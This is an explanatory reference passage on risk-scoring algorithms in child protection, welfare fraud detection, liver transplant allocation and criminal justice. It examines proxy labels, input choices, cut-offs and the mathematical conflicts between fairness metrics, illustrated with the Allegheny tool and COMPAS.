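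The tool's inputs can also create a feedback loop. The tool counts earlier allegations, including those that investigators did not substantiate, until the county has to delete them, which happens after about 16 months for an unfounded report. A family investigated because of the tool may therefore have a longer record when the next call comes.

How closely removal tracks harm, and for which children, is disputed. The 2026 study cites research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children "with the same potential for future maltreatment". If Allegheny's caseworkers and courts behave similarly, a score trained on removal will overestimate Black children's risk of harm. The study also cites evidence that maltreatment is more common among Black children, largely because they are more likely to be poor, so an unbiased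 label would probably still show some racial gap. The Michigan figure also depends on a proxy, because the research measured future maltreatment by whether the agency opened another investigation within six months.

### The check against hospital records

The developers recognised that their model might be predicting the system's response instead of harm, and tested it on records the agency did not create. For the first version, they linked reported children to records of visits and admissions at the children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Among children whose highest removal score was 20, 3.14% had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those whose highest score was 1. The rates for self-inflicted injuries were 0.65% and 0.03%. The rates for accidental falls, which should have much less to do with neglect, differed far less, at 5.25% and 3.79%.

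This is the best evidence that the score carries information about harm, but it paired each child's highest score with hospital visits from any time in the study, including visits before the report. So an injury may have led to the report and to the records that raised the score.

Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the test for the second version and, in one analysis, counted only hospital visits after the child was reported. The table compares children above the high-risk threshold with all other reported children. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the two groups were equally likely to have such a visit.

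| Hospital visit after the report | Odds ratio, Black children | Odds ratio, other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The link is weaker for Black children on all three measures of harm, so a high score is a weaker indicator of injury risk for them than for other children. We would expect this if removals of Black children depended more on factors other than danger. But the tool also predicted the label it was trained to predict slightly less well for Black children (AUC of 0.74 against 0.77), so some of the difference may have another cause.

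The cancer row was meant as a check, since neglect should not cause cancer. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation between scores and cancer visits, and took this as a sign that the tool picks out only abuse-related injuries. For all children together, the correlation was indeed weak, with an odds ratio of 1.23 that could be due to chance. But among children who were not Black, a high score was associated with cancer visits about as strongly as with injuries from abuse, and the 95% confidence interval for cancer, 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. This result may still be due to chance, because cancer is rare and the developers made several comparisons. Or high-scoring families may use this hospital more for everything, in which case the injury figures exaggerate the link between scores and harm.

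### Racial disparities after the tool arrived

Many people expected the tool to worsen racial disparities. About half of the county's neglect reports involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its residents are Black. The most thorough study of the question, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), covers 93,650 reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. Screeners could choose whether to investigate 79,725 of them.

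The researchers compared the gap between reports involving Black children and those involving only White children before and after August 2016. For removals, they also used abuse reports as a control group. The county investigates all abuse reports regardless of score, so a change in the racial gap unrelated to the tool should appear there too.

| Gap between reports involving Black and White children | Before the tool | Estimated change |
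|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Investigated, for similar reports with the same score | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Investigated, scores of 18–20 only | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |
| Child removed within three months | 3.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Child removed within three months, using the control group | 3.5 points | −1.7 points |

The first four changes are statistically significant at the 1% level, but the last only at the 10% level. The gap in investigations narrowed most at scores where the tool made an investigation the default, and the researchers think the default caused much of the narrowing. They warn that a score without a default may have different effects. Across all scores, the gap narrowed sharply in 2016 and then widened again over time, but the narrowing among high scores lasted.

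Caseworkers and judges never see the score, so the tool could affect removals only by changing which families the county investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues find signs that it mainly led the county to investigate more White children at high risk of removal, whom screeners had previously missed. Some of the narrowing of the racial gap in removals may therefore come from removing more White children rather than fewer Black children, which is an improvement only if the additional children were in danger.

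The researchers argue that decisions improved for both groups. They counted a case as missed if a child entered foster care within six months of a report that screeners had turned away. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months fell from 37.0% to 35.6% of reports for White children and from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black children, although they became more common at the highest scores.

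Both measures rely on removal, which is also what the tool predicts. A county that follows a removal score will tend to miss fewer removals, whether or not removal is a good sign of harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume children enter foster care only when someone has maltreated them, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts remove children by mistake. But the tool changed which families came before the courts, and mistaken removals may be more common in some kinds of family than in others. Their alternative measure, investigations that substantiated nothing, fell by 18% for both groups. This is less reassuring because the developers rejected substantiation in 2017 as having little meaning for these reports.

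The study also provides little evidence about the present label, because for more than two-thirds of the period after the tool's arrival, screeners used the first version, in which a high score could come from the re-referral model. The results are better evidence about giving screeners a score and a default than about training a score on removal alone.

Two of the three researchers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, have a stake in the findings. They built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose all this, and other researchers can apply to the county for the data. The estimates also changed between draft and publication. In the draft, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) reported that the tool had closed 83% of the gap in investigations among the highest-scoring tenth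 of reports, a figure quoted in the county's 2024 research review. The published figure is 65%, for a somewhat wider band of high scores.

A Stanford University evaluation commissioned by the county gives similar but weaker evidence. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. They concluded that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared. They could not fully separate the tool's effect from those of the pandemic and new policies introduced alongside the tool. The county's summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), is more positive and mentions "suggestive evidence" that the racial difference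 in removals had disappeared.

These studies all measure what screeners did with the score, so none of them shows that the score itself is free of racial bias. The Pulitzer Center reported a separate analysis, which found that if the tool had decided alone and sent a similar share of calls for investigation, it would have picked two-thirds of the Black children and about half of the others. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody designed the tool to work alone. That is a fair defence of the county's practice, but it means the good results depend on screeners continuing to overrule the score.

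### Trials that used other outcomes

Two randomised trials of child-protection scores elsewhere avoid some of these problems. Grimon and Mills, in *Better Together?* (2025), gave workers access to a score for some reports but not others, in a trial of 4,681 cases. The trial took place in Larimer County, Colorado. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. A child-protection office does not decide who is admitted to hospital with an injury, so this is much stronger evidence of less harm than a change in removals would be. The score seems to have helped by freeing workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation, which would make it useful even with an imperfect label. Only about 4% of the children involved with the agency there were Black, so the trial can say little about Black families in a place like Pittsburgh. It also belongs to a research programme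 led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, according to the acknowledgements in *Better Together?*

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) tested a risk score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Later reports are a weaker measure of harm than injuries, and are close to the measure that Allegheny abandoned as a label. They may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer live in the home that prompted the complaints.

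Oregon stopped using its child-protection algorithm and California dropped plans for one, both partly over fears about racial bias, but Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties use such algorithms. The think tank FREOPP reports that the federal agency responsible for child welfare published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities such models offer.

### Honest mistakes in a fraud label

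Benefit agencies face a similar problem with fraud. Their claim records show whether an official decided that a claim was wrong, but rarely whether the claimant intended to deceive, which fraud requires.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to new claimants waiting for their first payment. The model picks out requests that look suspicious, and staff review them before paying. Its label counted honest mistakes as well as fraud.

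Suppose that 2% of requests are fraudulent in each of two groups. Another 2% in group A contain an honest mistake, compared with 6% in group B, where more people fill in the form in a second language. The label counts both fraud and mistakes, so its base rate is 4% in A and 8% in B. A model that predicts the label well will rate group B as twice as risky, although fraud is equally common in both groups.

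Counting mistakes along with fraud is defensible if the department's aim is to avoid paying the wrong amount, since a mistake can cost as much as a lie. It is much harder to defend if a high score leads staff to treat the claimant as a suspect. Someone who misread a question needs help with the form, and a delay could leave that person without money for food or rent. Because the department used one label for mistakes and lies, staff could not tell from the score which response was appropriate.

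In February 2024 the department analysed the model's fairness and found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The Guardian reported the result that December, after the campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law. The model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others, with differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department redacted which groups fared worse, and it had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion. It still judged that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate", partly because a member of staff always makes the final decision. This safeguard helps claimants whom staff clear quickly, but it does not prevent the uneven delays and checks that come before the decision.

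### Learning from earlier investigations in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a risk score to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model had 315 inputs and was trained on the results of 12,707 earlier investigations. The city had no such results for people it had never investigated, so the training data depended on whom its officials had chosen to investigate.

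Suppose, for example, that 5% of recipients in each of two groups break the rules. Inspectors check 100 people at random in group A and find 5 violations. In group B, they check 100 people reported by their neighbours and find 30. If the records do not show why inspectors chose each person, a model trained on them will estimate the risk at 5% in A and 30% in B, and the city will send its next 200 inspections to B.

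This time the inspectors choose people in B at random and find 10 violations. B's recorded rate falls to 40 in 300, or 13%. Unlike the patrols in the policing example, which kept adding to a count of crimes, more inspections bring the estimate closer to the true rate. But B's recorded rate will stay above 5% however many more people the inspectors check, because the 30 early cases remain in the file. Inspectors who follow the score will never return to group A, so the honest people they inspect will all be in B. The city could break the loop by inspecting some people at random from both groups and training the model only on those results.

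Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained Rotterdam's model and training data and published their findings in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. Women, parents, younger people and people who did not speak fluent Dutch tended to get higher risk scores. Neither the reporters nor the city had evidence of who had cheated beyond the investigations used to train the model, so neither could show how much of each difference reflected real cheating and how much was error.

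Rotterdam stopped using the score in 2021, the year the city's audit office warned that the score could produce biased results. Amsterdam later piloted a score it had designed to be fairer, then abandoned it.

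## Inputs, groupings and cut-offs

An agency that has chosen a label must still decide which records go into the score, whose scores to combine, how high a score must be to trigger action, and how far into the future to look. Allegheny County's child-protection tool uses court-ordered removal as its label, and its developers called one of these further choices, the threshold for keeping an input, "rather arbitrary". Marissa Gerchick and colleagues quote that remark in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit that examines the tool's design decisions as policy decisions. They had the model's weights, three months of live scores from early 2021, and records of referrals from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables. The county had moved to a newer version by the time they published, but they believed several of the same decisions still shaped it.

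### One score for a household

Allegheny's screeners see only the highest score among the children in a report. The county could instead have shown them every child's score, or only the score of the child the call is about. In an ACLU example, a call is about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. Because one child scores 18 and there are children under 16, the whole family counts as high risk, which makes an investigation the default. The tool recommends against an investigation only if every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven.

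Taking the highest score among a household's children makes larger households more likely to get a high score. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 28% for two children and 48% for four. The real increase is smaller because siblings share many of the same records.

When the ACLU looked at children's individual scores, Black and other families had similar shares at every score except 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households were high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children. (The ACLU followed the county in counting a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral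 as Black.)

There is a reasonable case for using the highest score. The county required its staff to assess every child on a referral long before it had the tool, and it says the choice of which child to list as the alleged victim is "somewhat arbitrary". A screener who saw only the five-year-old's score might leave the 15-year-old in danger. But the developers mostly reported the model's accuracy for individual children, while the county uses it on households. When the ACLU measured performance in ways closer to actual use, it sometimes found lower accuracy, more false alarms and wider racial gaps. A county should test the model on whatever grouping it chooses.

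### Inputs that barely change accuracy

Builders often choose inputs by how much they improve the area under the curve (AUC). If every person who had the outcome is paired with every person who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk score to the person who had the outcome, with ties counted as half.

Suppose a court later removes Ann and Ben from their homes but not Cal, Dee or Eve, which makes six pairs of one removed child and one who stayed at home. One model ranks the children Ann, Cal, Ben, Dee, Eve. Ann is above all three of the children who stayed at home and Ben is above two of them, so the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and has an AUC of 0.83. A second model ranks them Ben, Cal, Ann, Dee, Eve, and its AUC is also 0.83. The AUC therefore can't be used to choose between the models, even though an agency that can investigate only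 one family will visit Ann's under the first and Ben's under the second.

The ACLU found something similar in Allegheny. It retrained the model without juvenile probation records, and the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, which means the new model would rank about two more of every 1,000 random pairs wrongly. Among families with a probation record, the share labelled high risk would have fallen by more than 10%. Such a record appeared in 27% of Black households and 9% of others. The AUC still fell by less than 0.01 when the ACLU also removed mental-health and addiction records and every input that shows whether someone has ever been in a given public system.

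Models with different inputs can be almost equally accurate, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. This happens because inputs overlap. If a family's earlier child-protection records already contain most of what its probation file could add, a model without the file can put more weight on those records and rank most families in nearly the same order. Choosing among such models is then a policy decision, which someone has to make on grounds other than accuracy, such as simplicity, the cost of the data, whether families can contest the inputs, or which families the score will flag.

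The developers had already given up a little accuracy for a simpler model. They used LASSO, which penalises large weights and so drops many inputs. Of the penalties they tried, they chose the strongest one that kept the AUC within one standard error of the best result. The county could have accepted a similarly small loss in AUC to leave out probation records.

An input may be useful even if it changes the AUC only slightly. The AUC averages over all pairs of children, and most households have no probation record, so the record could matter more for the minority who have one. But the AUC here measures how well the model predicts removal. An input could improve predictions of removal while worsening predictions of danger, so even a large gain would not have shown that the records help find children in danger.

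Some inputs also describe only people who rely on public services. Allegheny's mental-health and addiction records come from public agencies, so a parent with a private therapist probably does not appear in them. The ACLU found that, among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, those whose alleged perpetrator had such a record scored up to three points higher. That is enough to raise a child's score from 15 to the threshold of 18.

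In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), a review the county commissioned before launch, Dare and Gambrill defended the use of these databases by arguing that staff were already entitled to consult them. They recognised that this argument depends on the assumption that a diligent screener could have found the same information. A screener might find a ten-year-old mental-health record and decide that it was irrelevant to the call, whereas the model gives it the same weight in every case.

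### Records that never expire

The Allegheny developers used the phrase "ever in" for inputs that record whether a person has ever been in a particular system. A parent who spent one night in the county jail at 19, without a conviction, still has such a record at 40. So does a parent who once enrolled in Medicaid, even if they never used it. The ACLU counted the households in which at least one person had such a record.

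| "Ever in" record | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Large households are more likely to include someone with a record, so permanent inputs and the highest-score rule reinforce each other. Among referrals that listed at least five people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the permanent "ever in" inputs, the gap was 15.6 points and the AUC was again 0.737. Removing these inputs would therefore have had almost no effect on accuracy, but it would have narrowed the gap by only about a tenth.

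Developers can reduce the effect of a record as it ages. One of the tool's other inputs was the number of days since a parent with a mental-health or addiction history had last used those services, and developers could also count only jail stays from the past five years. How long an old offence should count against someone is partly a question about second chances, which courts and legislatures usually debate in public, but here the developers decided it when they defined a variable. Families often don't know that the tool exists, and screeners don't see the exact inputs behind a score, so neither can easily challenge an old record.

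The tool's supporters can point to the 2026 study by two of its developers and a colleague, which found that racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after screeners began using the tool. That is evidence that screeners did better with the tool than without it, but not that they needed the probation or "ever in" records to do so.

### Race-blind scores and proxy inputs

About 69% of the Allegheny households with a juvenile-probation record are Black. A model that uses this record will partly track race even if nobody gives it anyone's race. The same applies to any proxy input, and a little algebra shows how strong the effect is. Let Y be the label, G the group and Z an input such as neighbourhood. The best prediction from Z alone is

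E[Y | Z] = Σ P(G = g | Z) × E[Y | Z, G = g],

where the sum runs over the groups. The prediction for a neighbourhood is the average of the groups' rates there, weighted by each group's share of the residents.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the records show the outcome for 10% of group A and 20% of group B in every neighbourhood. In the north of the city 90% of residents belong to A, and in the south 90% belong to B. A model that uses group membership predicts 10% for A and 20% for B. A model that uses only the neighbourhood predicts 11% in the north and 19% in the south. Its average prediction is 11.8% for A and 18.2% for B, so deleting group membership narrows the gap only from 10 points to 6.4. It also creates new errors, because members of A who live in the south now get a prediction of 19% instead of 10%. Adding other inputs that help identify the group, such as language or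 school, would bring the gap back towards 10 points.

Deleting the neighbourhood as well would give everyone a score of 15%. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the recorded rates differ. If group B really is ill more often, the equal score will deprive its members of care, but if officials just record the outcome more readily for B, it removes an error. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that trained a program in the 1980s on its past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the staff's discrimination against women and people with an immigrant background. When the labels are past decisions biased in this way, any input that correlates with an applicant's sex or background improves the predictions, so a builder who selects inputs for accuracy will tend to keep it.

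Some researchers prefer to include race as an explicit input. Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than men of any other group, which researchers attribute to differences in conditions such as access to care and exposure to carcinogens. A model without race can therefore underestimate a Black smoker's risk and fail to recommend a scan. Coots and colleagues report that the American Thoracic Society has recommended adding race-aware models to the national screening guidelines, partly to find more high-risk patients from racial minorities.

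Opponents argue that including race in a medical formula encourages doctors to think of it as a biological cause and to treat patients differently because of it. They have criticised a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean section. The original version used race and ethnicity, and gave White women systematically higher chances of success than Black or Hispanic women. Some researchers suspect that doctors therefore counselled these groups differently about attempting a vaginal birth. Coots and colleagues think race probably stood in for factors the calculator did not measure, such as income, education and access to care. The calculator's developers later produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy for each group, so their results don't show whether the change helped Black and Hispanic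 women.

Coots and colleagues argue that a score's effects on patients matter more than its list of inputs. If so, the case for using race depends on the label, meaning the outcome the score is trained to predict. Cancer diagnoses are a fairly close measure of what screening is meant to find, so better predictions of them should help patients. Adding race to a prediction of medical spending makes the prediction more accurate, but it can still lower the priority of Black patients relative to equally ill patients of other races.

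Leaving race out does not fix a biased label either. If the records miss more true cases in one group than in another, a builder has to know each person's group to correct the scores. An agency can exclude race from a score but keep it on file to check the results. The ACLU could compare the 33% and 20% figures only because Allegheny had recorded race.

### The ratio of harms behind a cut-off

A score usually affects someone only when it crosses a cut-off. Let p be a person's chance of the outcome, c_FP the cost of a needless intervention (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of a missed one (a false negative). The best cut-off follows in three steps:

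1. If the agency acts, the intervention is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c_FP.
2. If the agency does nothing, it misses a case with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c_FN.
3. Acting is better when (1 − p)c_FP < p × c_FN, which rearranges to p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, anyone who intervenes above a cut-off t is treating a miss as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless intervention. At a cut-off of 50%, the two errors count as equally bad, and at 20% a miss counts as four times as bad.

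The recommended cut-off for one US lung-cancer model is a 2% risk, which implies that a missed cancer counts 49 times as much as an unnecessary scan. Coots and colleagues describe such a cut-off as the point where a scan's expected benefits equal its expected burdens, which include the price, time off work, anxiety, and complications from biopsies that turn out to be unnecessary. In the data they examined, 62% of White people, 74% of Black people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people were above 2%. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the cut-off to about 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people, which implies a ratio of about 82, and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people, which implies a ratio of about 37. Equalising screening rates this way would, in effect, give less weight to a missed cancer in a Black patient than in a patient from any of the other groups.

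The costs in the formula depend on what happens after the score. Dare and Gambrill acknowledged that a risk model makes both kinds of error at any cut-off, and recommended that the response to a high score in Allegheny be supportive and as unintrusive as possible. Such a response reduces c_FP, which justifies a lower cut-off. They may have been too optimistic about how families experience an investigation, which can end with a child in foster care.

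A less effective intervention justifies a higher cut-off. If it prevents the harm in only a third of cases, failing to intervene causes a third as much harm on average, so the ratio of nine falls to three and the cut-off rises from 10% to 25%. A needless investigation mostly harms the family, while a missed case harms the child and may also bring public blame on the agency. Officials who fear that blame may choose a lower cut-off than the families would.

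Allegheny's cut-off of 18 is a rank, not a probability, and covers children whose estimated chance of removal would have put them in the top 15% of the developers' test data from 2010 to 2014. Even among children who scored 20, fewer than half were later removed, so investigating all of them makes sense only if a missed removal is worse than a needless investigation. The probability behind a rank can also change over time. If a score of 18 once meant a 10% chance of removal and removals became half as common, it would mean 5%. The cut-off would then imply that a missed removal is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, up from 9 times, although nobody had decided to change it. A fixed budget can also change this ratio, because a hospital that loses half its places must raise its cut-off even if its view of the harms has not changed.

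When a label is biased, the same cut-off implies a different trade-off between missed cases and needless treatments in each group. In the earlier example, the records miss 20% of true cases in group A and 50% in group B, and wrongly include 10% of non-cases in both. A clinic that wants to treat everyone in A with a true risk of at least 10% must set its cut-off at a recorded risk of 17%. In B, that recorded risk corresponds to a true risk of 17.5%. The clinic is therefore acting as though a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless treatment in A, but less than five times as bad in B. The clinic may not intend this difference, which is easy to miss because both groups have the same cut-off.

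### How far ahead to look

Builders must also choose how many years of a person's future to count. The UK has had to reconsider this choice for liver transplants. Since March 2018, its National Liver Offering Scheme has offered most livers from donors who died of brain injury to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

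According to the British Liver Trust, the health service considered three goals for the scheme: prioritising the sickest patients, those likely to live longest after a transplant, or those whose lives a transplant would extend most. Each goal would pick a different person, and the scheme uses the third. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two models this goal requires, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The score is the difference between the two predictions, counting only the next five years.

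An invented pair of patients shows why the five-year limit matters.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 25 years | 10 years |
| Gain within 5 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Gain within 15 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 22 years | 9 years |

The older patient gets the liver with a five-year horizon, and the younger one gets it with a 15-year horizon. The order changes at 12 years, and no medical fact about either patient determines which horizon is right.

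The pattern was similar among real patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit. The score predicted a median gain of 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures showed liver disease of similar severity in both groups. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because the score counts no more than five years (1,826 days). Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. That prediction may be unreliable, since patients who receive a liver leave the waiting list and nobody learns how long they would have lived without one.

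In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups argue that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. They explain that the scheme's designers lacked longer-term data when they set the limit, and ask for more weight on years of life beyond it. A longer horizon would probably help patients in their thirties and forties, but perhaps not the youngest adults. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares, over a longer period, patients who received a liver with patients who did not. The gain was 6.43 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69, and 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29. These figures are rough, because the patients who received livers may have differed from the others in many ways, but they do not show the two-to-one advantage that the five-year score gives older patients.

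In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplants did not get worse. Later results were more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, the share has been between 6% and 12%.

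Survival is also a poor measure of need for some patients. One person who gave testimony to the charities had itching so severe that they could hardly sleep, but such a symptom does not mean that death is near. The scheme puts some of these patients in a separate group, ranks them mainly by waiting time, and sets aside about 10% of the livers for them. The size of that share is another value choice, and it cannot be calculated from the survival models.

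Officials updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in committee, they set the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero, even though the input was statistically significant. A full review followed. PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025 endorses the review's draft recommendations, which included a score based on need, with measures of quality of life, and an end to using age as an unadjusted input. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's undated *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

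A score based on need would make the five-year limit on survival after a transplant much less important, because the sickest patients would come first regardless of how long they were likely to live with a new liver. Some livers would also go to people who would get fewer years from them.

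## What fairness metrics measure when the outcome is a proxy

An institution uses a cut-off to decide whom to flag. After the follow-up period, the records show which flagged and unflagged people had the recorded outcome, and fairness metrics compare those counts between groups. In this invented example, a court flags defendants above a cut-off, and the recorded outcome is a new arrest within two years.

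| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and had a new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged but had no new arrest | 200 | 120 |

### Four metrics and the values behind them

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the court flags, here 50% in A and 30% in B. People who want equal selection rates think the same share of each group should get the help or scrutiny, regardless of its members' records. US employment law has a loose version of this idea, the four-fifths rule, which treats it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well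 suited to hiring and admissions but difficult to justify when predicting reoffending.

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the court flagged. It is 200 of 500 in group A (40%) and 120 of 700 in group B (17%). Equal false positive rates reflect the view that people who will stay out of trouble should face the same risk of detention, whichever group they belong to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* links this metric to due process in detention decisions.

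The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the court did not flag. It is 40% in both groups. This rate matters most to people who worry about missed cases. For example, if a flag leads to a second medical test, a higher false negative rate in one group means a larger share of its ill members go without that test.

*Precision*, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and it is 60% in both groups. When precision is equal, a flag means the same thing in each group, so a judge has no statistical reason to treat two flagged defendants differently. Calibration applies the same idea at every score. (A calibrated score can still have unequal precision if one group's flagged members mostly have very high scores and the other's are mostly just above the cut-off.)

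### Why a score cannot equalise all of them

The court in the example has equal precision and equal false negative rates, but its false positive rates are far apart. Chouldechova showed that this gap is unavoidable. Take a group of n people with base rate p:

1. In this group, np people have the outcome. The court flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes np(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags.
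3. Dividing the false flags by n(1 − p), the number of people without the outcome, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the last two factors multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 at a base rate of 0.5, giving a false positive rate of 40%, and 0.43 at a base rate of 0.3, giving 17%. The formula contains nothing about the model or its inputs, so redesigning the model can't close this gap while the PPV, FNR and base rates stay the same.

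The court could instead lower A's false positive rate to 17% and keep precision at 60%, but A's false negative rate would then rise from 40% to 74%. Or it could use a different cut-off for each group and accept that a flag would mean different things in A and B. Chouldechova thinks using different cut-offs may be preferable in some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

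- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can be both calibrated and balanced, for people with the outcome and for people without it, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups' base rates are equal. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Unless x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction, this rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates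 must be the same too.

The calibrated hospital score in the first table of this reference shows the conflict. A high score meant a 60% chance of admission and a low score meant a 10% chance. Among patients who were admitted, the average score was 30% in group A and 46% in group B. Among those who were not, it was 12% in group A and 18% in group B. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that the theorem also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

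Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can equalise one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate, but that doing so is no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some other test, so adding more tests does not solve the problem. They also note that researchers on educational and employment tests ran into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

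Exact equality may be unnecessary. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models were roughly fair on several conflicting metrics when small gaps were acceptable. However, Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that a score can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if it is almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal. Both findings make sense because the size of the conflict depends on the base rates. If the base rates in the court example were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 40% and 33%, a gap that some courts might tolerate.

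### The COMPAS dispute

The base rates in Broward County were further apart than that. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as a flag.

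| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score was about equally accurate for both races (the last row of the table). According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, the company argued that a test cannot be biased if it is correct in equal proportions for all groups.

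ProPublica and its critics both calculated correctly. If both groups had the precision and false negative rate of ProPublica's whole sample, the difference in base rates alone would produce false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. This accounts for 16 of the 21 percentage points in the actual gap. Chouldechova found that a large gap remained even with a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought too low.

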